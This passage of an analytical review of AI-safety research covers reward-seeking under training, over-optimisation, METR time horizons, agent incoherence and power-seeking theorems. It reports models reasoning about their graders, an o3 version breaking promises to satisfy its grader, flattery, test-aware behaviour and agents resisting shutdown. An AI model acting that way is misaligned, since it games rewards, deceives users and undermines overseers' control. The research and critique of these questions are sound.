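To explain such differences, researchers need an account of what makes a trait more common during training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a simple form of training that keeps only the attempts that earn a reward. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%. After one round, the share that involves reasoning about the grader is 0.08/0.62, or 12.9%. After ten rounds at the same success rates, it is 66%. If the model learns to succeed just as often without reasoning about the grader, the share stops growing.

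Biologists calculate such changes with the Price equation. If *z* is a trait and *w* is success, the change in the average trait is

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where *w̄* is average success. The first term covers selection and the second covers changes in the trait as it passes to the next round. In the example, the first term is 0.018/0.62, which gives the rise of 2.9 points. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that this split is a form of accounting and not a law of how the quantities evolve. It is true whatever happens, so it can organise the data but can't predict the next round unless someone adds assumptions about *w* and Δ*z*.

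Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it empirically across several training pipelines.

*Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model, which predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in only one environment gets stronger only when the AI trains there, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards can get stronger in every environment. In simulations of the toy model, reward-seeking wins with enough environments, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local tricks do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes.

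The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practising a task without thinking about the grader does not improve the model's performance when it does think about the grader. He still hopes that most details of training will turn out not to matter and that a few quantities will determine the outcome, as with universality in physics.

Researchers could test the link between variety and reward-seeking directly by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on a few kinds of environment and others on many, and then measuring reward-seeking by the method of Højmark and colleagues. If variety made no difference, or reduced reward-seeking, the prediction would be wrong for that model. The researchers would first have to check that reward-seeking gave an advantage and carried over between environments. Otherwise they could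 later blame any failed prediction on a missing condition, as Quetelet could always blame an unnoticed cause.

### Testing the shape and the numbers

The claim that quality rises and then falls is much safer to rely on than the fitted curves. The table shows how each scores on the eight tests, and the scores are again judgements.

| Test | Quality rises, then falls | The fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
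| 1. Measurement | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Chance | Not stated | Not stated |
| 3. New data | Yes | Partly |
| 4. Sensitivity | Partly | Partly |
| 5. Control | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Mechanism | Yes | Partly |
| 7. Premises | – | – |
| 8. Precision | Yes | Partly |

Quality can be measured well in the experiments, because the gold score is true quality by definition, but measuring it is much harder with people. Another weakness of the curves is that *d* means different things for different methods.

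For reinforcement learning, small errors in *a* or *b* can seriously distort the predicted peak, because its formula has the ratio *a*/*b* in an exponent. In the earlier example, the peak came at a divergence of about 20. If *b* is really 10% lower, the peak comes at 35, and if *b* is 10% higher, it comes at 13. A developer who estimated *b* from a smaller model could easily be off by 10%.

Gao and colleagues also tested a way to limit over-optimisation by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gold score still depended only on the distance reached, so the penalty worked like stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. They also calculated that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with fresh feedback and a new reward model for each, should add *bd* ln *k* to the gain. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain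 from 1.8 to 4.3. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, which they left for others to check.

The curve's general shape should carry over to new systems wherever training strongly optimises a fixed, imperfect proxy, though a developer may not train far enough to see the fall, and a better reward can postpone it. The constants should carry over only to similar reward models, feedback and training methods. For a model that can work out what its grader checks, the curve may not even have the same form. A developer would do better to have people judge a sample of answers at intervals during training than to calculate the stopping point from constants fitted to another system.

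## How AI failure grows with the length of the task

Over-optimisation curves describe how a model goes wrong during training. Developers also need to know how it goes wrong in use, especially as an agent that takes many steps with software tools and little supervision. One claim is that agents fail at a constant rate, like decaying atoms, so their chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. Another is that the longer a model reasons or acts, the less consistent its failures become, and the less they look like the pursuit of a goal.

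### Timing tasks on people

The nonprofit METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

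In March 2025, METR found that the time horizons of the best models were doubling about every seven months, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest, at 59 minutes (Ord 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

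Ajeya Cotra's forecast from the same month is an out-of-sample test of the trend. The long-run pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she guessed 24 hours in case the pace had risen. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, against five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would take to do them.

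The trend is more dependable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

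By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time as four months. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful.

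The trend therefore applies only to self-contained tasks that a program can check. Work inside companies is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these horizons, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

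### A half-life for AI agents

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has already come. (The minutes are those a person would need.) If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

so *T* is a half-life. Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives

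*t* = *T* × ln *p*/ln 0.5

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours (10 hours × 0.322) and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes (10 hours × 0.0145).

Reliability matters for planning, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. On this model, the 99% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time) is about a 69th of the 50% horizon, so it must double just over six times to reach the same length. An agent that now succeeds at half of day-long tasks would therefore succeed at 99% of them in about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, or in about two years if they double every four.

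Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

The formula fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. The measured length was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But Ord made the comparison by eye and called for a proper statistical test. The formula did not fit human performance. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would mean they completed 6% of those that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

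### Curves that agree in the middle

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve, the Weibull, has a second number *k* that lets the failure rate change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a reanalysis of METR's data in which *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's own log-logistic curve, *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^β), fitted slightly better still.

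The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, using round values for *k* and β.

| | Constant rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length for 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Length for 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

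The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost identical for long tasks, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord found a factor of 20 in the fits to real data and concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Data from around the 50% horizon can't show which curve is right, just as early data couldn't distinguish between World3's scenarios, which agreed until growth was about to end. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could change them substantially. The nine-minute figure therefore follows from the formula but is too precise as a forecast.

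### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

A falling *k* is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, so a single constant rate would imply 49% on two-hour tasks and 24% on four-hour tasks. The true averages are 53% and 36%, because the longer tasks that agents complete are mostly easy ones. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that agents become more reliable as they go on.

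Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve alone cannot rule it out. Every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, but it can also come from tasks in which the rate rises.

Real tasks do differ this much. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If its failure rate depended only on task length, then given its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, six attempts at such a task would all succeed or all fail less than 7% of the time. The simplest version of Ord's claim, in which every task has the same half-life, therefore fits these results very poorly. A version in which each task has its own half-life is consistent with them.

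Repeated runs can test that version too. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, which is 53% of the time in the example. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, both attempts succeeded more often than predicted for most of the leading models. Taken at face value, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord had come to think. But the result for METR's newer data disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

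Zhao also questions an assumption behind all these readings, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Accuracy on the first half also dropped in three further experiments, one of them on a model from a different company. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

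In the 48-step chains, the failure rate also rose within a single attempt, at least for some problems. The rate of full success was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant failure rate would imply. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway value and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, errors fell back to about the level of a short task. Chains of arithmetic are very different from software engineering, so METR's agents may behave differently. Evaluators could find out with little extra work by recording at fixed points whether each attempt is still on track.

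### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The success curve records how often agents fail but not how. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures come from steadily doing the wrong thing or from doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The division resembles Quetelet's distinction between constant and accidental causes. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12, 14, 12 and 14 has an average of 13, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, which gives a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A model that answers 6, 14, 8 and 12 has the same total error,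 but its average is right, so its incoherence is 100%.

The researchers adapted this formula to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, to questions about AI safety, and to programming tasks, where they compared which automatic tests the model's code passed. They collected at least 30 attempts per question in most experiments. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

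Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting the researchers measured. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

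This does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer on an attempt because it is already confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So the relation holds for lengths that the models chose themselves, but a developer who cut the budget to make a model more consistent might make it less consistent.

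The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. Both bias and variance fell as models got larger, but bias fell faster.

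Incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error, so it can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. If squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 20% to 33%.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging *E* answers from o4-mini divides its variance by *E* and leaves its bias unchanged. If the error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers would cut incoherence from 50% to 9%. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action, such as deleting files, and try it again.

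### Does inconsistency rule out a steady goal?

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents, and think it less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, safety researchers should worry less about an AI that schemes to gain power and more about unpredictable blunders and badly specified goals.

The argument is weakest where it moves from test questions to goals. A consistent error on a chemistry question is probably a misconception, which has little to do with the model's goals. A model with a harmful goal might answer every chemistry question correctly, because wrong answers would not serve that goal, and it would then show neither bias nor variance.

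A model can also give varied answers while pursuing the same goal. For example, a model whose goal is to fail a test with four options per question might pick one of the three wrong answers at random each time. If error is the squared distance from the right answer, a third of this model's error counts as incoherence, even though its goal never changes. Over a long task, an agent with a fixed goal might take a different route on every attempt. A fixed goal could likewise explain why the reward-seeking version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted.

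The paper anticipates part of this objection. The researchers used tasks with definite answers because bias has no meaning without a target, and they agree that finding hidden goals remains important. They also accept that if the training objective is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve. This exception is large because developers usually train on proxies.

They give two reasons to expect incoherence anyway. Very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal, so it is hard to train a system to pursue one. Errors also accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. The second reason is sound, but developers have a strong incentive to train agents to correct their errors, because otherwise the agents can't finish long tasks. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks must already make few serious mistakes or catch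 most of them. The same ability would help it pursue a wrong goal, if it had one.

### When AI speeds up its own trend

Both claims come from models that are already old, and the pace of improvement is changing. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

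The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecast that extended the old trend from October 2025 would have been nearly a year behind by October 2026. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

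The size of the change is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then growth at the old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. Outsiders can't easily choose between these readings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

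The steady doubling time was a trend rather than a law, but for several years its drivers, such as spending on computing power, changed fairly smoothly. Once AI does much of the research, the trend becomes a positive feedback loop, and METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Still, there is only a year of data on the new, faster pace, and extending it for several years would repeat the mistake of those who extended the old one.

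### Scoring the two claims

The table applies the eight tests to the constant failure rate and to the claim that incoherence grows with the length of reasoning.

| Test | Constant failure rate | Longer reasoning, more incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Chance | No | Partly |
| 3. New data | No | Partly |
| 4. Sensitivity | Partly | Yes |
| 5. Control | Untested | No |
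| 6. Mechanism | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Premises | No | – |
| 8. Precision | No | Yes |

The constant-rate formula assumes equal, independent risks throughout a task, but in Zhao's experiments the risks were neither equal nor independent of the task's length. The formula is still useful as a rule of thumb. On all three curves, the tasks an agent can do reliably are much shorter than those it completes half the time. For 80% success, a manager who plans on a third or less of the 50% horizon will be roughly right. None of the curves is reliable enough to use for 99% success.

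The claim about incoherence passes the test for sensitivity because three different definitions of bias and variance gave similar results, and the test for precision because it is only a claim about direction. These scores apply only to what the researchers measured. The forecast about advanced AI would score much lower because it extends a result about exam questions and programming tasks to the goals of systems that do not exist yet.

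Researchers could test that forecast more directly by training a model to pursue a known wrong goal, giving it tasks of increasing length, and measuring both how often the outcomes serve that goal and how much the answers vary. If the outcomes served the goal less often as the tasks grew longer, that would support the hot mess theory. But if the model kept advancing its goal in increasingly varied ways, a high incoherence score would not be reassuring.

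## Theorems and borrowed physics in arguments about AI failure

Some arguments about how advanced AI will fail rest on a theorem or a term from physics instead of fitted data. A theorem's conclusion is certain only for systems that meet its assumptions. A physical term is useful only if it refers to something people can measure and leads to a prediction they would not have made without it.

### Does a good controller need a model of the world?

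In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Readers often take this to mean that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. On this reading, a capable AI system must have a model of the world, which it could use to plan.

The proof establishes much less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted these fixed responses as the model. But the response may be the same in every situation. If a tank stays at the right level whenever its valve is closed, a valve rusted shut is a perfect regulator and, by this definition, also a model of the tank.

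Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. John Baez and John Wentworth had already noted in blog posts that the original paper doesn't prove what its title claims. Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The new theorem applies to more systems, including thermostats and animals, because it implies less about each one. The beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the rusted valve.

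Richens and colleagues assumed more about the agent and obtained a stronger result. Their agent must pursue many different goals, including goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Suppose an action leads to a certain result with probability *p*. The agent's choices are then enough to calculate *p* with an error of at most

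√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The calculation uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a door sticks 30% of the time, and the agent can choose between a goal that is met if the door sticks at most 20 times in 100 attempts and one that is met if it sticks more than 20 times. A competent agent will choose the second. If the threshold is 40 instead, it will choose the first. We can estimate how often the door sticks from the threshold at which the agent switches, so the agent's behaviour must contain that information.

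If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. But if *p* is 0.001, the limit on the error for 51 steps is 0.0067, more than six times *p* itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and still contain almost no information about rare events, which include most disasters.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a model at all. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. Earlier, in 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt had proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what.

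The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that the environment's rules stay fixed, neither of which is true of most real work. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its model of the environment to plan. Still, it shows that no agent can be reliably good at many long tasks in such an environment without information about how it works.

### Why most goals favour staying active

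Other theorems concern what an agent would do with its abilities. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay active and choose among outcomes A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that maximises reward stays active in the other 18. If staying active let the agent choose among 99 outcomes, shutdown would get the highest reward in only 1% of the assignments.

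Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To define "most" reward functions, they take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the outcomes in every possible way. If one action keeps open all the options that another does and more, once the outcomes are relabelled, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. They define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward that the best possible agent could obtain from it across many goals. In the example, with random rewards between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 after shutdown and 3/4 after staying active.

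The result holds without giving the agent a survival instinct. In the video game Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would take resources from people.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support fears of an AI catastrophe. Power in the theorems is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save whales. He notes that most people want money but few would rob a bank for it, because they have other goals. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

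Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Similarly, if shutdown in the small example can end in any of ten rooms with differently coloured lights, there are 13 outcomes and 10/13 of the assignments favour shutdown, although nothing important has changed. Surely no sensible agent would care about the colour of the lights, but ruling out such preferences requires knowing what agents care about, not just counting outcomes.

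Thorstad also objects that trained systems are not random draws from the rearrangements. A person who prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her did not come close to having the opposite values. Turner and colleagues had expressed a similar reservation, since designers try to specify good rewards. Suppose training makes 90% of systems prefer shutdown when their developers ask for it, and leaves the rest with random preferences. Only 7.5% of the systems would then resist shutdown, instead of 75%. That rate would still be alarming in very powerful systems, but it depends mostly on how often training fails and how the failures are distributed, which the theorem does not cover.

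Thorstad is too optimistic about the training of language models. He reports that GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumours when he asked it to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do when its training rewards the opposite. One version of o3, for example, made promises and then broke them to satisfy its grader.

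Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites extensions to some agents that choose suboptimally and to agents that learn their own goals. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Reward adjusts a model during training, and the model need not learn to seek it. The conflicting results on reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3 suggest that it varies between models.

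In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that they tend to protect their desires from change, as people worried about AI had expected, and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. This preference can work against keeping options open, because an agent with more choices ahead of it is harder to predict. In a discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea" which tendency would be stronger in a given decision.

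*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best defence of the theorems' central idea. Tarsney proves that power is useful for most goals in a more general setting, but also that many choices cannot be ranked by power. Money might open some options and political connections others, so knowing that an agent wants power would not tell us which it will choose. The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the idea contains some truth but may predict little about most decisions. This seems about right, so the theorems are least informative about present systems, which rarely have a good chance of near-absolute power.

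### Can training hit a target of zero volume?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much stronger claim. Each neural network is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its parameters. Yao argues that the set of safe networks has zero volume in this space, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, and concludes that training will almost surely never find a safe network.

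Even if the safe set had zero volume, this conclusion would not follow. If the target is the diagonal of a square, where *x* = *y*, a point chosen at random has zero chance of landing exactly on it, because the diagonal has no area. But training reduces an error instead of choosing points at random, and the natural error here is (*x* − *y*)². From the point (0.2, 0.8), one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, with a step size of 1/4 leads to (0.5, 0.5), which is on the diagonal. The same works with a million parameters that all have to be equal, because a single step can move each of them to their average. Smaller steps might never land exactly on the target but would get arbitrarily close, and the region *near* the target does have volume.

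Yao answers that a typical path through a high-dimensional space misses a sufficiently thin set. That is true of paths that have nothing to do with the set, but he assumes as an axiom that training paths are like this, which is the point in dispute. Whether training aims accurately at safety is a serious question, but the volume of the target isn't enough to settle it.

The proof that safe networks have zero volume also fails. Yao counts a network as safe if its safety margin is at least some required amount, and he states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Suppose the requirement is 3 and a network has a margin of 5. Continuity means that every network close enough to this one also has a margin above 3, and these networks fill a small ball, which has volume. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small step can always push the margin below the requirement, but lowering it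 from 5 to below 3 takes a step of at least some minimum size.

He then tries to extend the result to systems that are allowed a few errors, but gets the relation between the sets backwards. Every system that errs at most once in a million inputs also errs at most once in a thousand, so a looser standard admits more systems. His own simulation contradicts the theorem too. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. At that rate, drawing 1,000 policies at random would give a 98% chance of finding a safe one without any training.

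A separate counting argument in the same paper would also imply that computers can't do tasks they do all the time. Yao calculates that if only one of all the possible yes-or-no functions on 10 inputs is safe, the safe fraction is about 10^(−308). But the correct function for any other exact task, such as deciding whether a sum is right, is just as rare.

### How hard is it to check that a system is safe?

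Yao's result about verification is better founded. Yao starts with a logical formula with *m* variables, each true or false, and builds a system that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. A fast method for checking any system could therefore be used to check any formula quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

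The proof applies only when the permitted error rate is below 2^(−*m*), meaning that even one bad input is too many. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion from powerful AI, and he says this demand falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as *m* grows. Once *m* reaches 30, the proof no longer covers a tolerance of one in a billion, and at *m* = 100 it covers only tolerances below about one in 10³⁰. Developers can check looser tolerances by testing random inputs. Three billion tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

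Such testing is expensive, and it works only if the test inputs resemble those in real use and the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Yao also rightly warns that an attacker, or a capable system with bad goals, would search for the rare bad input instead of meeting it by chance. The hardness proof adds little to these practical reasons for concern.

The result also concerns the hardest systems anyone could construct. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists it with several similar results and notes that none of them shows that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, a short program that lets an agent read files in one folder and do nothing else may be easy to check, however complicated the agent is. Großmann still doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The hardness results support this doubt to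 the extent that they rule out a fast checker that works for every possible system.

### Phases, tipping points and energy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI safety as a "discrete phase", in a sense similar to the phases of water, which measurably expands and gives off heat when it freezes. The paper's theory comes from economics and concerns an agent that makes the best choices it can given a false picture of the world. Suppose a chatbot cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. It flatters users, they approve, and their approval confirms its belief that flattery is correct. The theory predicts that such behaviour can settle down or swing back and forth, and that gradually changing the reward can cause a sudden switch. The paper maps these outcomes in "phase diagrams" and compares them with experiments on six families of models.

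The phases correspond to something researchers can measure, which is how often a model flatters users at each level of reward. But explaining a sudden switch doesn't require physics, since a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands also switches suddenly when one price passes the other. The more distinctive prediction is that heavier penalties will not stop some kinds of deception unless the model's beliefs also change. This prediction would be just as clear and testable without the word "phase".

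Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, has done more to connect his terms to the inside of a model. Language models use a component called an attention head, which combines the words so far into a context that influences the next word. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for when the output of a single basic head turns from good to bad. The context and the possible answers are lists of numbers, and the head favours the answer whose list best matches the context.

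A simplified example shows how good output can lead to bad. Suppose the context initially gives the good answer a score of 10 and the bad answer 4. Each good word the model writes becomes part of the context, adding 1 to the good answer's score and 1.5 to the bad answer's. The scores are equal after 12 words, and then the output switches from good to bad. If each word added only 0.8 to the bad answer's score, the output would never switch.

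This is a real prediction about quantities researchers can read from the model. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that tests on six models confirmed it. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends it to a model with 12 billion parameters without adjusting it for that model. The paper also finds that the parts left out of the simple formula shift the tipping point by only about one step.

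The formula still does less than its publicity suggests. George Washington University's *First Principles* says that Johnson "has mapped the exact moment" when AI can flip from accurate to false, but the researchers first have to choose which phrases count as good and bad, such as "round" and "flat" for the shape of the Earth. No known list of numbers represents falsehood in general, so the formula cannot predict an error that nobody has thought of. Models also usually choose words partly at random, which makes the moment of the flip less exact.

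Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, translate attention into the physics of interacting magnetic spins. The paper's prediction comes from the arithmetic of attention, though the translation may suggest further ideas. Trade economists similarly kept the gravity equation after they had derived it from spending and no longer needed the analogy with Newton's law.

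A universal law of AI safety proposed on an online forum uses physics much more loosely. It concerns the gap between an agent's capacity to turn energy into action and the physical limits on doing so. Energy is measurable, but this gap has no unit, and the proposal leaves open whether anyone can define it formally. Energy is also a poor guide to harm. Boiling a litre of water takes far more energy than sending the command that deletes a hospital's records. The Technocrats made a similar mistake when they judged tyres by the energy needed to make them. The proposal is right that computers need electricity and a physical location, so people can control them by switching them off or restricting their supply. However, this does not help predict which systems will fail.

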